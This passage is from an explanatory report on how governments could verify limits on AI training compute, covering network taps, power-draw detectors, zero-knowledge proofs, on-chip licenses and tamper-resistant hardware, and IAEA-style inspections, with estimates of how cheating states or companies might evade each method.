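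Two developers, Amodo and Ulyssean, have built prototype network taps, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. The first versions would probably suit inference better than training, because prompts and answers make up a small stream of data that is easy to record. Taps for training have to handle the gradients too, or surround an entire training cluster. Amodo is studying whether simple glass splitters still work at the speeds of the fastest data center networks.

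### How many records to check

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1% of the records false, 500 checks are almost certain to expose the prover:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The total number of records barely matters, so 500 checks work as well for a billion jobs as for a million. As with missing chips, rarer violations take more checks to detect. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 500 checks have a 39% chance of finding at least one.

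At a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a secret training run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 1% of a month's computing, so 500 checks a month would probably catch it. At a company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the same run would use only 0.07%, and the verifier would need about 4,500 checks for a 95% chance of catching it, which is still a tiny share of the jobs such a company runs.

This calculation assumes that every job leaves a record of about the same size and that repeating a false job always exposes it. It also ignores honest records that fail the check for technical reasons. If that happened once in every 1,000 checks, the verifier would find four or five failures in 4,500 checks at an honest company, and about seven or eight at one hiding the run. The verifier couldn't reliably tell the two apart from a single audit.

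### Why honest runs can disagree

Harmless failures occur because computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds 0.4 and 0.4 first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

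An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the software or with the number of requests it handles together. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. Occasionally this changes which token the model picks next, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. If the verifier reruns the computation and demands an exact match, it may accuse an honest company, but if it allows small differences, a cheater can hide data in them.

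The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* has the prover record everything that affects the order of addition, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the way the model is divided among the chips. Of these factors, only the number of requests in each batch changes while the model is running, so the prover needs to log just one extra number to track it.

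One critic replied online that a single unpredictable component would prevent a match, and that any software update could too. The critic feared that companies would move their serious work to unmonitored chips to avoid the trouble. The author answered that widely used inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but still thought training would be much harder.

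Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making training exactly repeatable slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by only 1.6% to 8.2%. But very large models often need to be divided among chips in a way that requires more communication, and the settings that make this communication repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss.

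A verifier could also repeat only part of a training step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking a company that fine-tunes a model for a client. The company records hashes of the values passing between blocks of layers, and the client can then choose particular layers and steps to check. This reduces the computation needed for each check and helps show where a discrepancy began.

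### Measuring power

Re-execution can check only jobs that left a record. To find other jobs, inspectors can measure the chips' power use. During training, chips repeat a cycle of calculating, exchanging gradients and updating the weights, which gives their power use a recognizable rhythm.

Researchers have tested this idea at several levels. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the built-in readings of power, temperature and memory use from nine types of Nvidia chip. For *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data center.

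All three groups also tried to disguise the training. The table shows how well each detector did.

| Measurement | Without disguise | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Classified 97% of recordings correctly | Caught 48–88% of training, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Chips' own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
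| Simulated data center meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Caught at least 96% of training | Caught as little as 27% in five minutes, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

Even a developer who escaped detection by disguising training would lose much of the benefit. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise slowed training by 28% to 69%. The disguise that worked best against the simulated meter didn't slow the chips, but in small trials the developer needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

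The results based on the chips' own readings hold only if owners cannot falsify those readings. A probe or meter avoids that problem, but the meter has not yet been tested in a real data center. It also identifies training by its regular rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle can cause false positives.

These detectors all rely on recognizing known patterns of training, which gives cheaters a reason to invent training that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore built a detector using only data from permitted work and had it flag everything that didn't match. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

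Such a detector's accuracy depends on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson mixed training into the recordings that set the alarm threshold, about 5% was enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden training entirely. The detector also raised no alarms during permitted work, so inspectors would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recording being made and later run some training themselves to see whether the alarm goes off.

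False alarms would also be a problem in a large data center. If each of 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. They could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips raised one together, which should happen during a large training run. Kimpson tested a single chip with a small model, so nobody knows how well this would work.

Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognizing training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could miss. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. In the worst case, based on measurements of A100 chips, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' capacity. (The figure can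 exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work.)

The upper bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under known conditions and the rules restricted how the owner ran the chips. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, 5.9% of peak capacity is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month. A real cheater might manage much less, but the bound is too loose to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Power readings are therefore more useful for deciding which chips to investigate than for calculating their total computation.

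### Checking what is in memory

A chip that is secretly training a model has to store the changing weights. The verifier can fill all of the chip's memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the chip returns them correctly, it has no room left for hidden weights. Repeating this regularly would erase the results of any secret training before they built up.

The chip has to answer quickly, because otherwise its owner could store the random data on another machine. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. No one has yet shown that a device elsewhere on the network can measure this difference reliably enough to tell which server holds the data. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) treats timing and memory measurements as complementing other evidence but lacking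 the guarantees that cryptography can provide.

Frequent checks would also interrupt normal work. According to estimates for the network tap design, clearing a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and clearing its storage drives would take hours. Amodo's experiments with memory wiping are at an early stage.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that it did a computation correctly without revealing its private data. If such proofs took little enough computation, the verifier wouldn't need a computer in a sealed room that holds the prover's private data.

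At present they are very expensive. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, doing the work itself would take

(2 × 1.3 × 10^10 × 2,048) ÷ (3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 0.4 seconds

The proof therefore took nearly 2,000 times as long as the work. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, an 18-day run would take about 25,000 years on the same chips.

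Random sampling could make proofs practical for inference much sooner. In the network tap design's example, 200,000 chips serve a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the requests were false. Larger models would need more chips for the same number of proofs. Existing proof systems replace the chips' arithmetic with a whole-number approximation, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips ran.

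Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose sampling for training as well. Before a run starts, the developer would publish hashes of its data, initial weights and training procedure. During the run, it would publish hashes of intermediate results while network taps recorded the traffic between nodes. The verifier could then pick a step and ask for a proof that a random sample of its calculations was correct. If 1% of the values were wrong, a random check of 4,605 of them would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing the error.

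The proofs could also include a running total of the FLOP used. A run that went over its declared limit could no longer produce a valid proof, so the verifier could enforce a compute threshold without seeing the model or the data. This would be much closer to what an agreement needs than a detector that only recognizes training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that their method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. They have not built a working version, but estimated that one could be ready in about three years. Their biggest technical risk is proving backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients. They write that nobody has demonstrated this for a model with even a million parameters.

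The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek's recent models. The first version would therefore cover only part of frontier training. Each proof applies only to the run the developer declared, so the verifier would still need taps, power readings or memory checks to find out whether the same chips had done something else.

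### What to test on a full-size cluster

The tests on real hardware used at most eight chips at once, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. Trials at full scale could show whether the methods still work.

To test traffic limits, a government could cap the connections in a cluster of 10,000 chips and pay a strong team to train the best model it can. The team should be free to use reinforcement learning, compression and a small unmonitored cluster. If the cap slowed the team a hundredfold, it would be a serious barrier, because a run that normally takes 29 days would take about eight years. With only a threefold slowdown, the same run would take three months.

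Re-execution needs a long trial with honest users. A company could install taps on a busy commercial service for several months while a verifier re-ran randomly chosen jobs and measured how often honest records failed. At one failure per 100,000 checks, an audit of 4,500 records would raise a false alarm less than 5% of the time, so any failure would deserve an investigation. At one per 1,000, nearly every audit would contain failures, and a cheater could dismiss real violations as technical faults. The company should also update its software during the trial, since the critic of exact replay expected updates to cause problems.

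Power detectors need a trial on hundreds of chips running the usual mix of customer requests, experiments and maintenance. A team should hide a training run among this work and be free to adapt to the detector. The cheaters in Kimpson's test couldn't adapt, and they didn't use the diluted form of LoRA that had been hardest for earlier detectors to catch.

Governments would have to repeat these trials as AI methods changed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. If developers learn to train with a hundredth of today's communication, a traffic limit that once slowed them a hundredfold may barely slow them.

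## Can chips be trusted to report or limit their own use?

Taps and power meters observe a chip's work from outside. The chip itself carries out every operation, so functions built into it could give inspectors the most detailed evidence. Baker and colleagues think these on-chip mechanisms could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But the inspected party owns the chip and may also have designed it, so inspectors need a reason to trust the chip's reports.

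### Signed reports of what a chip is running

Attestation is a signed report of a chip's firmware (the low-level code that operates the hardware) and settings. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

Nvidia includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centers. Software on the customer's server collects measurements that the chip has signed. An Nvidia service then compares them with the values that unaltered firmware should produce. These checks run daily or on request.

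A passing result is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip is running approved firmware, but it doesn't show whether the chip is training a model. To show that, the signed reports would also have to cover the server's software and the training program, and the verifier would have to recognize a forbidden job even if its programmers had disguised the code. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

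Frontier training also uses thousands of chips. Intel runs an attestation service that supports Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, individually or in groups. An Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on secure computing, covered the challenge of attesting a rack of dozens of processors and switches as one system.

### Checking where a chip is

Signal delay can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond of the server sending the number, the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Servers in several places can narrow down the location.

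Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a Georgetown University estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to tell neighboring data centers apart. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet.

If the owner extracts the private key, another machine near the server can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting this key as the main security problem. A chip can also stop answering. Inspectors would then know that something had happened to it, but would have to visit the site to find out whether it had broken or been moved to a secret cluster.

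### A license that runs out

Attestation and location checks only provide information, whereas a license can stop a chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version of "offline licensing" that also works on chips with no internet connection:

1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file that names the chip, numbers the license and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
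2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the firmware isn't an old version without the licensing function.
3. The chip checks the regulator's signature and its own identity number on the license. The license number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
4. If everything matches, the chip records the license number in memory that is hard to rewrite, then adds the allowance to a meter.
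5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and refuses to compute anything until it receives a new license.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second, so the license would last

10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 560,000 seconds, or 6.4 days

Suppose a regulator discovers a forbidden run on 10,000 H100s just after renewing their licenses. At 40% of peak speed, the chips can still do 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP before they stop. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes this cluster 29 days, so the regulator could stop it from finishing by refusing renewal within the first 22 days or so. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes three days and could finish on one license.

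Shorter licenses would stop chips sooner, but existing chips may not have room to record many of them. Petrie suggests recording them with tiny fuses that a chip can burn only once, and guesses that tens or hundreds might be spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, burns one per license and must last five years, each license has to cover 18 days, which is as long as the entire 70-billion-parameter training run in the earlier example. Alternatively, Petrie suggests that the chip could request fresh approval each time, which avoids the memory problem but complicates the system.

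A license in this design also runs down at the same rate whether the chip is training a model or answering customers' questions, so the regulator needs other evidence to decide whose license to refuse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that count operations or memory transfers instead, and chips that slow down rather than stop when a license expires, but a count of operations doesn't distinguish training from inference either.

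The hardest question for rival governments may be who signs the licenses. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators' signatures, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge a license. But if the United States and China both had to sign every renewal, either could shut down the other's data centers by not signing. If one signature were enough, each government could keep renewing its own licenses. A panel that included other countries could avoid both problems, provided the two governments trusted it with the power to shut down their data centers.

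### Chips that cannot join a larger cluster

Another approach is to build the traffic limit into the chips. Scher and Thiergart credit a 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues with an early version of the idea. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but slowly with anything outside the set. The outside connection is fast enough for inference but too slow for ordinary training across several sets.

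If chips refused fast connections to chips outside their set, a set of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak would need about seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than six years to reach 10^25. Nobody would have to read the owner's code to enforce this limit. Rewiring the building wouldn't get around it, so a cheat would have to alter the chips. Like a limit on the cables, it would still be vulnerable to training methods that need little communication.

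### A second processor inside the case

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, comes closest to what a compute threshold needs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al.) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". All data to or from the chip would pass through this processor.

The guarantee processors in a cluster could count the computation done on a model, exchange signed totals and confirm that the model used less than, say, 10^25 FLOP. The verifier would not learn the exact total or anything about the code or data. The processors could also enforce rules, such as refusing to continue a training run above the threshold without a license. Either the owner or a group of states could set these rules. To keep every device up to date, each processor could block its chip unless the owner installed new firmware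 about every three months.

If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, inspectors can verify past work as long as they notice later that someone has tampered with many devices, but to guarantee future behavior, the device must disable the chip before the attacker gets around the rules.

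Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. They guess that buyers might accept 1% to 2% extra cost ordinarily and 5% if regulation required it. On a $30,000 H100, 5% would be $1,500.

### How long new chips would take to spread

The table shows what is available now and how long the rest might take. The lead times are researchers' estimates, measured from when serious work begins.

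| Mechanism | What it needs | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of firmware | Already in the H100 and later Nvidia chips | None |
| Location by signal delay | Protected keys and software, which Nvidia offers for newer chips | None for a basic version |
| Expiring license | New firmware on chips with suitable security features, such as the H100 | Up to 1 year, or 2–4 years for a more secure version in hardware |
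| Fixed sets | Minor changes to existing technology if inspectors have physical access | No firm estimate |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips | A new device and a sealed case | Less than 2 years to design and test one version |
| FlexHEG built into the chip | A new chip design | 1–4 years before sales begin |

Firmware could reach chips that companies already own, but the manufacturer would have to sign it and the owners would have to install it. A new chip design reaches only new buyers. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, and every chip sold from a certain date has the new design, its share of all computing power after t months is about

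1 − 2^(−t/9)

The new design would make up half of the total after nine months and 90% after two and a half years. With one to four years of development first, reaching 90% would take 3.5 to 6.5 years. *Technical Options* gives a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for flexHEG chips to displace the others in frontier development. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years when sales began, reaching 90% would take a little over four years from then, instead of two and a half.

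A treaty can't rely on old chips becoming a small share of the total, because they would still work. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's earlier count. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, two years of development would leave about 126 million H100-equivalents without the new function. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would be less than 0.01% of them. Each year saved in development would therefore help a verifier more than replacing old chips faster afterward, and the old chips would need some other form of monitoring.

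### Neither side has reason to trust the other's chip

The owner keeps the chip in its own building and has unlimited time to attack it. For example, disturbing the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature sometimes makes the chip accept altered firmware. Petrie thinks attacks on the hardware might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That would stop many smugglers. But if a technician could disable the controls on one chip a day, 50 technicians could do so on 10,000 chips in 200 days, which a government could easily afford. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could do it much faster.

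The chip's designer can hide a backdoor, a secret way to control the chip or read its data. Nvidia's attestation relies on the company's own keys and servers, so a Chinese inspector who used it to check an American data center would have to trust an American company. An American inspector would have even less reason to trust a report from a Huawei chip in China, where the government could pressure both the designer and the owner.

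Petrie and colleagues would publish the guarantee processor's full design so that both governments could search it for backdoors. Each government would also need to know that the factory had followed the design. Inspectors could compare a random sample of finished processors with the published plans, but Baker and colleagues list doing this reliably as one of the unsolved problems.

Sealed cases that reveal tampering would help against a dishonest owner, as long as inspectors could visit without notice. Another safeguard would be to use processors from several independent makers and accept a result only when they all agree. A backdoor in one maker's processors would then not be enough to produce a false report, though one dishonest maker could still block honest reports.

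No one has yet shown that any of these remedies works against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-funded governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favor location checks and licenses but say that such firmware is "not intended to achieve perfect security"; they want it to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That is a reasonable goal for export controls, because every disabled chip helps, but it may not be enough for a treaty, which could fail because of one cluster.

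Trials could show how far apart the two standards are. Each government's security agency could spend a year attacking several hundred sealed chips while the other side's inspectors looked for damage. If freeing a chip without leaving traces cost far more than the $30,000 price of an H100, a cheater would do better to look for unprotected chips. In a second trial, one side would hide backdoors in some processors and the other would try to find them.

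Some designs from 2026 don't rely on chips to report or limit their own use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, for instance, proposes recording the traffic on the cables instead, so neither side has to trust the other's chips, and Nvidia and Huawei wouldn't have to redesign anything.

### American bills, Nvidia's software and China's objections

American lawmakers want chips to report their location because of smuggling, not to verify a treaty on training. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventory checks, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the bill as drafted would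 allow facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves.

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defense package. One of those two would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, but Congress still had to pass the package.

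The chip industry's trade association opposed the Chip Security Act in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to reporters' request to confirm this. But Foster's account is plausible, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence product already uses server data and signal delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

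Nvidia has been much firmer about remote shutdown. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). Fleet Intelligence fits that position, because its software on the customer's server can read the machine's state but can't change it.

Nvidia launched the software as an option for customers. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

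Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as 2.5 H100s, together they would provide only about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Its attestation works on Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the H100, although the H100 supports attestation through other services. The chips' owner also has to install the software, which a government with a secret cluster would not do.

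The Chip Security Act would leave even larger gaps if governments used it for a treaty. It covers only chips that leave the United States, while China would also want to check the ones that stay. It also does not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities" in its chips, according to Vietnam Star. If the United States makes tracking compulsory for export control, China may find the same function harder to accept in a treaty. China would also have another reason to prefer Huawei's chips, whose reports American inspectors would be least able to trust.

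## Would states and companies accept the inspections?

Most verification schemes eventually send people into data centers, because someone has to check the seals on chip cases and confirm that every network cable runs through a tap. The data center's owner has to decide what those people may see, and its government whether to admit inspectors from a rival country.

### What inspectors would do at a data center

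Suppose a company has declared a site with 100,000 H100s under an agreement that bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Before inspectors visit, the company sends them a floor plan, a list of serial numbers, and diagrams of the network and power supply.

The inspectors would probably start with the chips. They would pick servers at random, compare serial numbers with the list and have each chip sign a fresh random number, which a non-working replica can't do. About 800 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could exceed the limit in a year. If 800 had gone missing from this site, 375 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At five minutes a chip, four pairs of inspectors could finish those checks in a day.

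Next, the inspectors would trace the cables and look for any missing from the diagram, since a hidden fiber could carry data past the taps. They would attach seals to cabinets and monitoring devices, and put cameras at the loading doors and meters on the power lines. A good seal has a pattern that is very hard to copy, so inspectors can photograph it and compare it with the photograph on their next visit.

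Just as nuclear inspectors sample material, these inspectors would choose recorded jobs at random and rerun them. They would also talk to the staff. If a technician remembers that a hall was closed for repairs in March, but the meter shows it running at full power that month, someone would have to explain the difference.

### Living there, visiting, or arriving unannounced

| Arrangement | What it can find | What it can miss |
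|---|---|---|
| Permanent presence | Chips entering or leaving, new cables, unusual shifts | Forbidden work that looks like permitted work; other sites |
| Routine visits | Missing chips, broken seals, records that disagree | Short runs between visits, unless devices recorded them |
| Challenge inspections | A hidden cluster that someone already suspects | Clusters nobody suspects; files deleted before inspectors get in |

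Rival governments have accepted permanent inspectors before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, up to 30 Americans lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Routine visits are cheaper but easy to slip past. A forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s. If inspectors make four surprise visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls during the run is

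1 − (1 − 29/365)^4 ≈ 28%

On 100,000 H100s the run takes three days, and the chance drops to about 3%. Visits alone can't enforce such a limit, so inspectors would mainly check that nobody has tampered with the devices that record the work between visits.

The chemical weapons treaty is the obvious model for challenge inspections, but its timetable is too slow. The host country can delay entry to the suspected site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. Monitoring the exits during those hours would stop anyone from driving chips away, but staff inside could still erase the model and its logs.

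### How nuclear inspectors account for material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, inspects nuclear material around the world under what it calls safeguards. Governments declare their material, and each facility keeps accounts that work like a bank statement:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA compares the result with a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency also sets a deadline for detecting a loss, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For fresh plutonium, the deadline is about a month.

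An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of computing time, as nuclear safeguards do for plutonium. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, so inspectors would have to explain any gap in the recorded hours that came close to that total. The deadline for detecting a gap would be harder to copy, because a large cluster can use 7 million hours in three days. The quantity would also be harder to set, because physicists know fairly well how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows the size of the smallest dangerous training run.

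Records of nuclear material contain measurement errors too. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA compensates with cameras, seals and instruments that run continuously. This precedent is encouraging for AI, where company records may be off by 6%, which is also far too much for verifying a low limit. But the extra devices for data centers are much less mature.

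### The sites that nobody declared

Nuclear accounting failed in Iraq because it covered only declared material. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared uranium and found it in order, while Iraq secretly worked on enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same site.

Samples worked better in North Korea. In 1992 its government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium in one batch. Laboratory analysis indicated several batches, so there was probably more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two more sites, partly on the basis of American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

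Outsiders found Iran's enrichment plants before inspectors did. An exile group revealed the one at Natanz in August 2002, and the American, British and French governments exposed another at Fordow in 2009. Under the rules Iran was following in 2002, it had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could build most of one without declaring it. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring governments to declare a data center when they decide to build it.

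After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, and more than 140 countries now apply it. These countries declare related research and equipment manufacturing as well as nuclear material, and inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may also swab surfaces for microscopic traces. In 2003, such samples revealed enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop that the government had renovated before letting inspectors in. A chip with erased memory carries no comparable trace of the model it trained, so inspectors at a suspected data center would depend much more on arriving early.

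### Which nuclear tools carry over to AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and discusses three in detail. She considers how technically difficult each would be, whether it needs several countries, who would want it and how soon it could start.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
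| Database of public information | News, patents, research papers, leaks and chip shipments, sorted by country, company and model | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the rules require | Companies publish compute summaries, incidents and results of attempts to break their safeguards | Medium: depends on the companies' goodwill |
| Itemized list of all nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment at a data center | Low: needs an authority that can demand it |

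The IAEA's database gathers and labels new items automatically twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. A similar database for AI would take little staff time. But Krawec grades each tool by how easily people could introduce it, and the easiest one would reveal the least about secret training. The inventory list gets the lowest grade for ease, yet compute accounting can't work without it.

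She also finds that the IAEA's strength comes from comparing what governments report with what inspectors measure and with information from other sources. This kind of comparison exposed North Korea's false declaration. For AI, she recommends starting an international research program on verification, perhaps within an existing organization such as the OECD, before creating a new inspectorate.

### What the host could lose

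Inspectors could take a model's weights, the algorithms behind it, customers' data or evidence of military work. The weights are valuable, and even a large model's can fit on a pocket-sized drive. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters occupy about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A host would therefore search inspectors and keep their equipment on site afterward.

The sealed evaluation room described earlier limits leaks by releasing only answers that both sides agreed on in advance. Suppose the room performs 4,500 checks a month and reports only "pass" or "fail" for each. A dishonest verifier's computer could leak information by choosing which checks fail. If the rules allow at most five failures before the checks stop, there are about 1.5 × 10^16 ways to choose those five, so the computer could leak about 54 bits, or seven bytes, a month, which is far too little to steal a model.

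An algorithm is easier to steal, because an inspector may be able to remember it. A whiteboard or a careless answer in an interview could reveal an idea that took a year to find. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that even a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up, and considers talks on nontechnical subjects much safer. To limit leaks, hosts could agree on the interview questions beforehand or have a minder in the room, though few employees will report a violation in front of a minder.

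The chemical weapons treaty allows "managed access", which lets a host cover equipment and remove sensitive papers before inspectors come in. It also lets the host log off its computers. Logging off barely hinders an inspection of a chemical plant, but in a data center it could hide what the inspectors came to check.

In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design from IAEA inspectors. Brazil and the IAEA eventually agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and the uranium going in and out. A network tap around a group of chips would similarly let inspectors check the data going in and out, but disguised training is much harder to recognize than uranium.

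Mixed teams are another safeguard. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since 1991, and the IAEA checks both. For AI, American and Chinese inspectors could work in pairs with people from third countries, so that nobody is alone with the equipment. Hosts can usually reject individual inspectors, which is reasonable if they suspect a spy, but they can also abuse this right. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

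### Military data centers

Nuclear safeguards are a poor guide to inspecting military AI work, because they mostly exclude military activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of peaceful activities, and only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which facilities to open to inspection. An AI agreement that copied this arrangement would exempt the United States and China, the two countries most important to cover, from mandatory inspections.

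A possible compromise is to exempt a fixed number of chips from inspection. Inspectors would count them at the gate of a military site and never go inside. To keep a secret run from reaching the limit within a year, the allowance would have to be below about 800 H100s for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, or 79,000 for a limit of 10^27. Armed forces might accept an allowance of 79,000 chips but almost certainly not one of 800. The allowance would have to be smaller if a government were willing to train for longer than a year.

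The alternative is to check military computing without exposing it. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme to do this, and they also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Such separation would help with a commercial data center that happens to stand on a military base, but if a data center runs intelligence work, the security agencies would still have to trust the sealed room.

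### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

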